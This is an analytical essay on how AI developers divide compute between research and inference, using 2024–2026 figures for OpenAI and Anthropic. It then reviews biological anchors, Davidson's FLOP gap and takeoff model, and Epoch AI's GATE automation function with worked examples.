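OpenAI's split seems to have changed in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes it as roughly even between R&D and inference that year. An earlier projection that Epoch AI used puts 2025 R&D compute at about $9 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion and an R&D share of about 54%. The two estimates may draw on some of the same press reports, so their agreement is only modest evidence of a roughly even split.

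The final training run for GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's R&D spending had nearly doubled. The size of a flagship model's final training run is therefore a poor guide to how much its developer spends on research.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 have also leaked. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, they show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. The Microsoft figure doesn't separate compute used to train models from compute used to serve users.

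### Anthropic

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, as companies must before selling shares to the public. It disclosed Anthropic's total compute spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used the filing to estimate how much of that spending went to R&D.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Its cost of revenue, mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion, or at most 27% of this spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost no more than another $640 million. This leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides them, so the $640 million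 and $5.93 billion figures are estimates.

For the first half of 2025, the same method puts Anthropic's split at 44% for paying customers, 5% for free access and 51% for the rest. Anthropic therefore shifted towards R&D over the following year, whereas OpenAI had shifted towards inference between 2024 and 2025.

Amodei has said that research gets fewer chips when customers use more than a developer forecast. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in that year, and the company says in its filing that demand consistently exceeded the compute available, yet serving paying customers took a smaller share. This is partly because the cost of serving them fell from 88 to 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic may also have chosen to protect research when customers wanted more, or been unable to move chips between uses quickly. The accounts are consistent with any of these explanations.

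The split may have changed again since then. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, an amended filing from November 2 puts compute and infrastructure spending at $9.86 billion for the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but the Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* that demand exceeded supply and the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. If all $5 billion was a third-quarter expense and went to serving customers, then serving customers accounted for at least half of that quarter's spending.

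### Google, Meta and SpaceX

For developers inside larger companies, even total compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s for research, training and inference combined, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The interval is wide because Google also rents chips to cloud customers and uses them for other internal purposes, and outsiders can't tell how many each use gets. The same problem affects Epoch's estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs.

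Google's published accounts don't show how it splits its compute between training and running models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, notes that the results of Google's cloud division exclude DeepMind's training costs. The division's profits can therefore look high however much Google spends on training.

Each percentage in the table is a share of the company's total compute spending in the period. "Disclosed" means the company published the number, although the source listed may be a secondhand report.

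| Company | Period | Category | Amount | Share | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | All R&D | $5 billion | 74% | Epoch AI | Leaked, partly estimated |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Final runs (part of R&D) | $0.48 billion | 7% | Denain and Wu | Estimated |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% | Epoch AI | Leaked |
| OpenAI | 2025 | All R&D | about $9 billion | about half | Epoch AI | Estimated (projection) |
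| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | All R&D | $141 million | – | Denain and Wu | Disclosed |
| MiniMax | Models released in 2025 | Final runs | about $32 million | – | Denain and Wu | Estimated |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | R&D, outside providers only | $216 million | – | Denain and Wu | Disclosed |
| Z.ai | Models released Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | Final runs | about $27 million | – | Denain and Wu | Estimated |
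| Anthropic | Jan – Jun 2025 | Paying customers | $1.02 billion | at most 44% | Tom's Hardware | Disclosed |
| Anthropic | Jan – Jun 2025 | Free access | at most $0.12 billion | at most 5% | Tom's Hardware | Estimated |
| Anthropic | Jan – Jun 2025 | R&D and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least 51% | Tom's Hardware | Estimated |
| Anthropic | Jan – Jun 2026 | Paying customers | $2.38 billion | at most 27% | Tom's Hardware | Disclosed |
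| Anthropic | Jan – Jun 2026 | Free access | at most $0.64 billion | at most 7% | Tom's Hardware | Estimated |
| Anthropic | Jan – Jun 2026 | R&D and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | at least 66% | Tom's Hardware | Estimated |
| Anthropic | Jul – Sep 2026 | All uses | $9.86 billion | 100% | Sacra | Disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | End of 2025 | All uses | 1.58 million H100 equivalents | 100% | Epoch AI | Estimated |
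| Meta Superintelligence Labs | End of 2025 | All uses | 1.00 million H100 equivalents | 100% | Epoch AI | Estimated |
| SpaceXAI | End of 2025 | All uses | 0.62 million H100 equivalents | 100% | Epoch AI | Estimated |

### What makes the shares hard to compare

Shares of spending differ from shares of FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because researchers wait between runs, fix errors and restart failed jobs. If OpenAI's chips reached 30% of their peak rate in final runs, 15% in other research and 10% when serving users, final runs would have accounted for about 18% of its R&D FLOP in 2024, compared with 10% of its R&D dollars. Inference would have accounted for 18% of all FLOP, compared with 26% of the dollars. Dollar shares are the right ones for testing the least-cost rule, but they have to be converted to FLOP shares for a growth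 model that tracks a stock of FLOP.

Dollar figures depend on whether a developer rents or owns its chips. Epoch AI's OpenAI figures use cloud rents, while *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) includes an approach that assigns each final training run part of the hardware's purchase price. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 and lasts four years. Its owner records a cost of $10,000 a year, excluding electricity and buildings, while a customer who rents it at $2 an hour pays about $17,500 a year. A developer that trains on 100,000 chips it owns and serves users from 100,000 it rents uses half its chips for training, but training accounts for only 36% of its chip spending.

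AI developers may also use chips that other companies own. SpaceX is training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre, according to its stock-market filing, which Willison (2026) quotes. Under rental agreements described in the same filing, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II. An estimate that assigned all those chips to their owner would count some of Anthropic's compute as SpaceX's.

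Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because much of its chip time goes to generating answers. Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning as part of a final training run and the generation of synthetic data as R&D. If they classified chip time by what the chips were doing instead of what the work was for, much of both would count as inference.

The R&D share also depends on whether compute for free users is counted as R&D. Anthropic's cost of revenue covers paying customers, so subtracting only that from total compute would leave 73% for R&D in the first half of 2026, instead of 66%. The difference could be much larger for OpenAI, which serves around a billion people, many of whom don't pay.

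AI agents that work inside the laboratory are harder to classify. Running them is inference, but developers count it as research spending. If agents used a fifth of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on R&D and internal use, all inference would account for 47% of its compute instead of 34%. This category may be growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, spending that starts at 1% of a fixed research budget would reach 32% in five months.

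### Parity and investor funding

If all R&D counts as training, training takes about 50% to 74% of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is consistent with rough parity only in the weak sense that training and running models each take between 10% and 90% of compute.

A stricter test depends on what counts as training. OpenAI spent about $0.48 billion on final training runs in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so final runs took 21% of the two combined. Under the parity rule, this split costs least if the exchange rate is 0.27. If training includes all R&D, its share is 74% and the corresponding rate is 2.8, about ten times as high.

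Timing matters as much, because the rule applies to a model's whole life. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. When spending grows this fast, the result depends on which periods an analyst uses for research and for inference.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent up to $3.02 billion on serving paying and free users. R&D is 66% of combined spending if this is added to R&D spending from the same six months, and 28% if it is added to R&D spending from a year earlier. A *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute spending for all of 2025 at $7.3 billion, which implies about $5 billion in the second half. If 51% to 66% of that went to R&D, as in the periods before and after, then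 using R&D spending from six months earlier gives R&D a share of 46% to 52%. The near-even split therefore depends on choosing a six-month lag.

Another possible explanation for the high R&D shares is that investors have been paying for growth. The parity rule does not account for the source of a company's money, but a company with ample outside funding can spend more on research than its revenue would cover, in the hope of earning more later. If this explanation is right, such a company should spend more on compute than it receives in revenue, and its R&D share should fall as investors begin to expect profits.

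OpenAI's R&D share fell from 74% in 2024 to about half in 2025, which fits this account. Anthropic's figures fit only in part. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute per dollar of revenue in early 2025 but only $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. Its R&D share rose as it came to depend less on investors, whereas this account predicts a fall. By mid-2026, Anthropic still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised, so it had not yet spent most of its investors' money, though that money may have made it easier to sign large contracts for future chips.

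The two explanations are hard to tell apart while budgets grow quickly, because parity over a model's life also implies a high R&D share in each year's accounts. Their predictions would differ more if growth stopped. At an exchange rate of one, the parity rule implies that training would settle at half of spending, whatever the source of funds. If investors' money has been keeping research above that level, research's share would fall once investors stopped paying for it. The size of the fall would depend on how much research customers' payments could support.

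## How much compute does it take to automate a task?

To compare the two uses of compute, a growth model needs one assumption about how many tasks a better-trained AI model can do and another about how much inference compute it takes to replace a person at each task. There is little direct evidence on either, so modellers began with the human brain, which already does every task that people do.

### Biological anchors

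The draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It compares the training compute such a system would need with forecasts of chip prices, algorithmic efficiency and willingness to spend. It estimates the compute needed using six "anchors", which are biological quantities that might indicate the right scale.

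The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. *GATE* quotes this as about 10^24 FLOP over the first 30 years of life. The evolution anchor is far larger because it counts the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals in the evolution of the human brain. The genome anchor assumes that a model needs about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, since the genome is what evolution passes on to a newborn.

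The other three anchors assume that the finished model uses about as much compute per second as a brain, and work out how much training a network of that size requires:

training compute = compute per second × seconds per example × number of examples

They differ in how long the model must work on an example before it learns whether it did well, which Cotra calls the horizon. Predicting the next word gives feedback immediately, while managing a project may give none for months. If the number of examples stays the same, lengthening the horizon from ten seconds to a month multiplies training compute by about 260,000, or 5.4 OOM. Cotra gave the six anchors a combined probability of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low.

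Several of these figures depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power. *GATE* uses one by Carlsmith (2020), which puts the brain at the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. One way to make such an estimate is to count the signals that cross the brain's synapses each second and assign a number of FLOP to each signal. If 10^14 synapses each pass one signal a second and a signal is worth 10 FLOP, the total is 10^15 FLOP per second. The number of FLOP per signal is the least certain part of this calculation. Over 30 years, 10^15 FLOP per second adds up to 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is the lifetime anchor.

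### The FLOP gap

Cotra's method gives a single threshold for transformative AI. A growth model also has to account for less capable systems, because they may add to output and pay for further investment long before anyone reaches that threshold. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, therefore added a second point, AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than to train AI at this 20% point. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

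Davidson's best guess is a gap of 4 OOM, from 10^32 FLOP for 20% of tasks to 10^36 for all of them, using the algorithms of 2020. He considers anything from 1 to 8 OOM plausible, because the evidence points in different directions:

| Evidence | Reasoning | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of AI in 2023 | A model trained with 10^27 FLOP would still fall short of 20% of tasks, and 10^36 is enough for all | Under 9 OOM |
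| Language models | GPT-3 took 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and two more jumps of that size might cross the gap | About 5 OOM |
| Brain size | A brain ten times as large might add 120 IQ points, and a model ten times as large takes 100 times the training compute | About 2 OOM |
| Horizon length | Easy tasks may need feedback after seconds and hard ones after months | Over 5 OOM |
| Workplace practice | Automating part of a job can be nearly as difficult as automating all of it | Smaller |

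None of this is strong evidence. People with brains 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher on average, and the brain-size argument extrapolates this correlation to a brain ten times the normal size, a step that Davidson himself calls heroic. The argument also depends on the same tasks being hard for AI and for people. If AI is much better at some tasks than at others, a limited system could automate many tasks early, and the gap would be wider.

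### How many hard tasks are there?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work into very small "atomistic" tasks, rank them by complexity, and describe the whole range with a probability distribution. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can. They prefer to measure a task's complexity by the compute a machine needs to carry it out, not the compute needed to train the machine. An automation index marks the most complex task that machines can do. The index grows at a constant rate set outside the model, so no one in this economy has to choose between training and inference.

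Everything then depends on how many tasks lie at each level of complexity. In one case there is no upper limit, and the share of tasks more complex than i is:

i^(−λ)

This is a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of rare, very complex tasks. Each tenfold increase in the index automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so people always have some left to do. In the other case, task complexity has a maximum, which Korinek and Suh justify by the finite computing power of the brain. In their simulations of this case, the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of the index until it reaches 100%.

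The assumed distribution of task complexity has a large effect on growth and wages. The simulations begin with machines, including ordinary equipment, doing 61% of tasks. If the distribution has a long tail and 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, people still do 32% of tasks after 20 years, and output grows by about 2% a year. If complexity has a maximum and the index reaches it in 20 years, output growth rises to 18% a year and wages collapse shortly before full automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) identifies the distribution of complexity as the main difference between these scenarios.

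A long tail can come from social choices as well as technical limits. Korinek and Suh point out that a society may refuse to automate some of the work of priests, judges or lawmakers. For the rest of the economy, the effect is the same as if that work were too complex to automate.

### GATE's automation function

*GATE* combines these ideas. It takes full automation from Cotra, the gap from Davidson, and a straight line in the logarithm of compute like the one in Korinek and Suh's bounded case. Between the two ends of the gap, the share of tasks that AI can do is:

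f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀)/(log C₁ − log C₀)

C is the system's capability, measured in effective FLOP. C₁ is the level at which AI can do every task. Its default is 10^36.5, the central value that *GATE* takes from Cotra. C₀ is the level at which automation takes off, and f₀ is the share of tasks already automated, 10% by default.

*GATE* sets the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and C₁. That run took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the distance is 10.8 OOM. The default fraction is 0.55, which makes the gap 5.9 OOM and puts C₀ at about 10^30.6 FLOP. *GATE* chooses 0.55 because some studies expect substantial automation within a decade, and training runs would reach about 10^30.5 FLOP in that time if recent trends continue. It describes the evidence as weak.

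With these values, each tenfold increase in capability adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. Going from 20% to 100% takes 5.3 orders of magnitude, compared with Davidson's 4.

The straight line is itself a strong assumption. Suppose that the first tenfold increase in compute after takeoff automates the same tasks as in *GATE*, but the rest follow a Pareto distribution. People would then still do 30% of tasks at 10^36.5 FLOP, the point at which *GATE* has automated every task. With the default elasticity of substitution, unlimited AI on the other 70% could multiply the labour composite by at most 6, or by 21 if everyone moved to the remaining tasks. With full automation there is no such limit. The two curves would be hard to tell apart from early data because they are close together at first.

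### What a digital worker costs to run

Capability in *GATE* includes the help that extra inference can give. If C_T is the compute of the largest training run, then:

C = C_T × M^(1/m)

Here m is the exchange rate, 2 by default, and M is the largest allowed increase in inference compute, 10^5 by default. Of the 5 OOM in M, 4 come from techniques such as repeated sampling and 1 comes from undoing overtraining, since the baseline for inference compute is the most overtrained version of the AI model. At the default exchange rate, 5 OOM of inference compute replace 2.5 OOM of training compute.

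Each task has a position i between 0, the easiest, and 1, the hardest. The compute needed to run one digital worker on it for a year is:

R = max(1, C_i/C_T)^m × 10^(15 + 9i)

C_i is the training compute at which AI can do the task without extra inference. The last factor is the minimum compute needed to run the AI on the task. *GATE* takes reading printed characters as the easiest task. An early network needed up to a million FLOP per character, which at 20 characters a second is about 10^15 FLOP a year. For the hardest task, *GATE* starts from Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, and raises it to 10^24 because brains are probably more efficient than software. The 9 in the formula is the number of orders of magnitude between 10^15 and 10^24.

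The number of digital workers on a task is the inference compute assigned to it divided by R.

Suppose the largest training run has used 10^31 effective FLOP. The resulting model can do 17% of tasks with the minimum runtime compute. With extra inference, it can match a model trained with 10^33.5 effective FLOP and do about 54% of tasks. For the hardest of these, a digital worker needs at least 8 × 10^19 FLOP a year if the model has the required training. This model has only 1/316 of that training, which multiplies the runtime compute by 316², or about 100,000, to 8 × 10^24 FLOP a year.

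The table shows how many digital workers 10^28 FLOP a year would support if all of it went to a single task. That amount is *GATE*'s starting value for inference, and it equals what the million H100 chips in the earlier example supply in a year.

| Position of the task | Training compute needed without extra inference | Minimum FLOP per worker per year | Digital workers, 10^31 training run | Digital workers, 10^33.5 training run |
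|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^30.6 | 8 × 10^15 | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 17% | 10^31 | 3 × 10^16 | 320 billion | 320 billion |
| 30% | 10^31.9 | 5 × 10^17 | 350 million | 20 billion |
| 40% | 10^32.5 | 4 × 10^18 | 2.1 million | 2.5 billion |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | 3 × 10^19 | 13,000 | 320 million |
| 54% | 10^33.5 | 8 × 10^19 | 1,200 | 120 million |
| 75% | 10^34.9 | 6 × 10^21 | none | 3,500 |

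AI can therefore be able to do a task before there is enough compute for it to do much of that task. With the smaller training run, replacing a million people on the task at 54% would take 800 times the available compute. Davidson reports that inference compute rarely limits automation in his own simulations. In *GATE*, by contrast, AI can become able to do a task while there is still too little compute to run it at scale, which becomes feasible with further training.

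The example also shows when more training saves compute overall. Supporting 120 million digital workers on the task at 54% takes 10^33 FLOP a year with the smaller training run and 10^28 with the larger one. The larger run uses 3.2 × 10^33 FLOP, and it would save that much in a little over three years on this task alone.

However, further training saves nothing on tasks that the model can already do without extra inference, so the exchange rate on these easy tasks is zero, compared with 2 on hard tasks. The value of training to *GATE*'s planner, which divides compute between training and running AI workers, therefore depends on which tasks limit output.

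### One scale for every task

All of these models place tasks on a single scale, so a system that can do the task at the 50% mark can also do every task below it. Real systems have more uneven strengths. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, for example, nearly matches the larger one on reasoning but not on factual knowledge. A job that needs both abilities has no obvious place on the scale. *GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out the differences between manual and cognitive work and between routine and non-routine work. Its planner also can't concentrate on a valuable task to automate it before the tasks below it, because economic incentives affect when tasks are automated but not the order in which they are automated.

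Physical work is the hardest case. Davidson restricts his scale to cognitive tasks, including the cognitive part of jobs such as plumbing, while *GATE* covers all labour. A digital worker that replaces a plumber also needs a robot, which the running-cost formula leaves out. It may also need training data that someone has to collect by doing the physical work. Neither Davidson nor *GATE* treats data as a separate input, and *GATE* acknowledges that this could make its automation dates too early.

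New tasks are another possible problem, since past automation has created new kinds of jobs. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old atomistic tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, involves defining a goal, drafting text and judging the result, all of which people did before. This reply works only if the tasks are small enough, and it is hard to observe what share of such small tasks AI has automated.

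The minimum amounts of compute needed to run automated tasks also fit poorly with how developers build AI models. *GATE* assumes that the most advanced model performs every automated task. Under the Chinchilla rule, a dense model trained with 10^31 FLOP would have about 290 trillion parameters and use 6 × 10^14 FLOP per token. The minimum compute for the task at 17% would then be enough for about 55 tokens a year. Such low minimums make sense only if much smaller models do the easy tasks, which is plausible but contradicts *GATE*'s assumption. So the huge numbers of digital workers on easy tasks mean little, though they hardly affect output, which depends mainly on the harder tasks.

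### How good are the brain anchors?

A brain and a neural network may need very different amounts of compute to learn the same thing. Davidson's median for training AGI is 12 orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor, so an estimate based on a child's learning is very different from one that applies the learning rates of neural networks to a model the size of a brain. The evolution anchor is also disputed. Ahuja and Schmidt review the criticisms in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and propose an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

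*GATE* defends the approach by citing a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1976 he estimated that the computers then used for machine vision would have to become 1.6 million times as powerful to match the part of the brain that handles sight. At one doubling every two years, that would take about 40 years, and by 2016 machine vision had become impressive. This is a single success, chosen in hindsight. Because the forecast concerned the computing power needed to run a system, it lends some support to using the brain to estimate that quantity, but much less to any estimate of training compute.

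*“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the criticisms of the method but defends it as useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. A growth model needs more than limits, because it must specify what share of tasks can be automated at each level of compute. *GATE* lets users set the threshold for full automation anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, and its simulation results change with that choice.

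### Thresholds and recent models

Some of the thresholds are in different units. Cotra estimated the compute needed with the machine-learning architectures of 2020, as *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains. *GATE* uses Cotra's 10^36.5 unchanged, although it measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of early 2025. If the compute needed for a given result halved every 9 to 16 months between 2020 and 2025, the equivalent 2025 figure would be 13 to 100 times lower. By its own account of algorithmic progress, *GATE*'s default threshold is therefore one to two orders of magnitude too high.

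The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even with the maximum extra inference, this gives a capability of 10^29.2 in *GATE*, below the takeoff point of 10^30.6. A run would need to be 23 times as large, or 23 times as efficient, to raise the automated share above its initial 10%. The Grok 4 run also falls short on Davidson's scale. Matching it with 2020 algorithms would take between 2 × 10^27 FLOP, at the slow rate of algorithmic progress he assumes, and 5 × 10^28 FLOP, at the fastest rate above. This range is 3 to 5 OOM below his figure for 20% of tasks.

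Test results suggest more ability than these positions imply. Ruiloba Portilla found that reasoning models trained with only about 10^25 FLOP could answer 70% of the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond. Korinek and Suh stress that the scale does not follow human difficulty, so such questions need not lie far above the first 10% of tasks. Arithmetic, for example, is hard for people and trivial for machines, while walking over rough ground is the reverse. Answering exam questions is also a small part of a scientist's job. High scores at modest training compute are therefore compatible with the thresholds, but only because the scale gives so little indication of which tasks come first.

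Income from AI is a more direct test. Davidson equates AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks with about $10 trillion a year of additional output, and AI that could readily do 1% with about $0.5 trillion. Anthropic's stock-market filing implies revenue of about $16 billion in the first half of 2026, or $32 billion at an annual rate. That one developer's revenue is about a sixteenth of the $0.5 trillion. Revenue understates what AI could do, because customers usually gain more than they pay and many firms have not yet adapted their work to use it.

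That revenue grew 14-fold in a year, which fits less well with *GATE*. At the start of its simulations, existing compute already supports over a trillion digital workers on any one of the first 10% of tasks. More AI on those tasks would raise the labour composite by less than 1%, so customers in the model have little reason to pay for much more of it until training runs pass about 10^28 FLOP. But developers' sales of AI work are growing rapidly, apparently with training runs below that size, although few have disclosed how much compute they used after 2024. This suggests that automation takes off earlier than *GATE* assumes by default. The revenue is still too small to settle the question, since Anthropic's is only about 0.03% of world output.

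An earlier takeoff could mean that full automation needs less than 10^36.5 FLOP, in which case the remaining tasks may follow quickly. It could also mean that the gap between the easiest tasks and full automation is wider, so that the remaining tasks take many more orders of magnitude of compute. We can't tell which is true from evidence about the easiest tasks. Epoch AI asks users to treat *GATE* as a guide to the general dynamics of automation and warns that its numbers are much less reliable.

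## What happens when a simulation divides compute by fixed rules?

An automation function specifies which tasks AI can do at each level of training compute. A simulation also needs a way to divide compute each year between training AI and running it. Davidson made these decisions in advance in his Full Takeoff Model by setting a growth rate or a limit for most uses of compute. The simulated world follows these settings whether or not doing so is profitable.

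Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He presented a draft in March 2023, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, and published a summary that June. The full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, explains his choices at length, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* outlines the mathematics. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the parameters and see how the results change.

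"Takeoff" here means the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Automating a task requires AI that can do it and enough compute to replace everyone who does it now.

### The allocation rules

The rules change at what Davidson calls "wake up", when companies and governments recognise how much AI is worth. He sets this at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. By his valuation of cognitive tasks, that would add roughly $3 trillion of output a year.

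| Quantity | Before wake-up | After wake-up | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | – | Doubles about every 3 years | – |
| Largest training run's share of world AI compute | – | Doubles or triples each year | About 10% |
| Spending on the largest training run | – | Follows from the two rows above | 1% of world output |
| Labour and equipment in hardware research | Grows 4% a year | Grows 17% a year | 1% of world output |
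| Human labour in software research | Grows 20% a year | Grows 25% a year | – |
| Share of compute running AI for software research | – | Rises quickly | About 20% |
| Share of compute running AI for hardware research | – | Rises quickly | – |
| Share of compute running AI for goods and services | Remainder | Remainder | – |

Davidson based the rates on rough historical comparisons. For chip spending, he looked at the chip industry's recent revenue growth, the time it takes to build a factory and wartime growth in munitions production. For hardware research, he looked at past growth in research budgets, including American defence and space research after the Second World War.

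He says the training share grows threefold a year, but he also gives its continuous growth rate as 72%, which only slightly more than doubles it each year. His estimates of takeoff speed fit the doubling, so the example below uses that.

### One simulated year

Suppose the largest training run so far has just reached 10^32 effective FLOP, Davidson's 20% point. Wake-up has already happened, and the training share is still below its limit.

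World spending on AI chips rises by 26% over the year. Each dollar also buys more computation, because past hardware research has improved the chips. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending leads to about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Annual research spending starts growing at 17% immediately after wake-up, but the growth rate of the cumulative total takes about eight years to rise from 5% to 10%. In the first years after wake-up, FLOP per dollar therefore still grows by only 26% a year, doubling about every three years.

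Software follows the same kind of equation with a weaker response. Each doubling of accumulated research leads to about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, which gives a gain of 37% over the year. The training share roughly doubles. The simulation multiplies these four changes to get the new largest training run:

1.26 × 1.26 × 1.37 × 2.05 ≈ 4.5

The largest run therefore grows by 0.65 OOM, to 4.5 × 10^32 effective FLOP. Once the training share reaches its limit, the same calculation gives annual growth of only a factor of 2.2, or 0.34 OOM.

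The larger training run increases the share of tasks that AI can do. If the remaining tasks are spread evenly over the FLOP gap of 4 orders of magnitude, AI can do 33% of tasks at the end of the year.

The simulation then divides the world's compute, labour and capital between goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each has its own production function, in which tasks are complements. If AI does a fraction x of the tasks, and people move to the rest, output rises by a factor between:

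1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3

With a third of tasks automated, AI multiplies the input to research by 1.5 to 3.4. The lower figure applies if AI only matches what people used to produce on each automated task, and the upper one applies if there is unlimited AI. These factors multiply the gains from human investment, so if investment doubles the input to hardware research and AI doubles it again, the input is four times as large. Davidson also assumes that research tasks are slightly easier to automate than tasks in the rest of the economy.

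Other inputs limit these gains. Some tasks need equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise world output only about sixfold if equipment stayed the same, but would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, compute for experiments takes the place of equipment, so a shortage of chips can slow progress no matter how many AI researchers are running.

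At the end of each year, the simulation updates the stocks of capital and compute and begins the next year. Higher output also increases the money available for training. If world output grows by 7% a year instead of 3%, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster.

### Results in 2023

Davidson first calculated how long takeoff would last if AI did nothing to speed it up. At the growth rates above, crossing a FLOP gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. The full simulation includes more bottlenecks and takes about 12 years if AI contributes nothing to research or output. Automation cuts this to about five years. In this best-guess scenario, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks by around 2039 and all of them in 2044.

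He then ran the simulation 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. The next table shows the results for his main distribution of training requirements and for a lower one with a median of about 10^31 FLOP. Each column is ranked separately, and the durations cover only runs that reach full automation before 2100.

| Percentile | Full automation, main distribution | Years from 20% to 100% | Full automation, lower requirement | Years from 20% to 100% |
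|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 0.8 | 2027 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2032 | 1.2 | 2028 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2.9 | 2033 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070 | 7.6 | 2044 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2054 | 6.1 |

The median takeoff is shorter than in the best-guess scenario partly because the random draws have a median FLOP gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4. Some draws also make research much easier to automate than other work. Davidson's own forecast was wider than the simulated one, with a median of three years and an 80% range from 0.3 to 20 years. He put more weight on both sudden jumps in capability and delays in gathering data and putting AI to use.

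The published medians differ. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff. Accounts of the random sampling also differ. Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the public code, treats Davidson's conservative and aggressive values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of each parameter, but Davidson writes in his summary that no draw falls outside them. These sources may describe different versions of the analysis.

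Progress speeds up sharply near the end of takeoff. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time of world output is 21 years. It falls to about eight years with five years left, and to about eight months with one year left. Davidson thinks these doubling times are too short because the simulation puts every new AI model to work immediately.

In Davidson's ranking, the training requirement for full automation affects the length of takeoff most, followed by the FLOP gap, the loss of efficiency when more researchers work in parallel, the returns to software research, and how much easier research is to automate than other work. None of the top seven parameters is an allocation rule. However, the ranking comes from changing one parameter at a time, and the rule for the training share matters much more when the FLOP gap is small. If the gap is two orders of magnitude and the training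 share can still grow tenfold, that growth alone covers one of the two, and takeoff lasts only two or three years even without help from AI.

A wider gap between the training compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and that needed to automate all of them lengthens takeoff but can bring full automation sooner. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap means that AI can do the first 20% of tasks after less training, so it starts helping with research earlier. This feedback also makes the date of full automation less sensitive to the requirement. Raising the requirement from 10^33 to 10^39 FLOP, while widening the gap from 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, delays full automation by only 12 years, from 2038 to 2050.

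### What fixed rules get right and wrong

Fixed rules are easy to check. A reader who thinks the training share will grow more slowly can lower its growth rate and see how the results change, without working out what a company would want or expect. The rules can also represent organisations that adjust slowly. If the training share doubles each year, it takes more than six years to rise from 0.1% to 10%. A planner who could move chips freely would make that change at once, but real developers have to raise money and book data centres long in advance.

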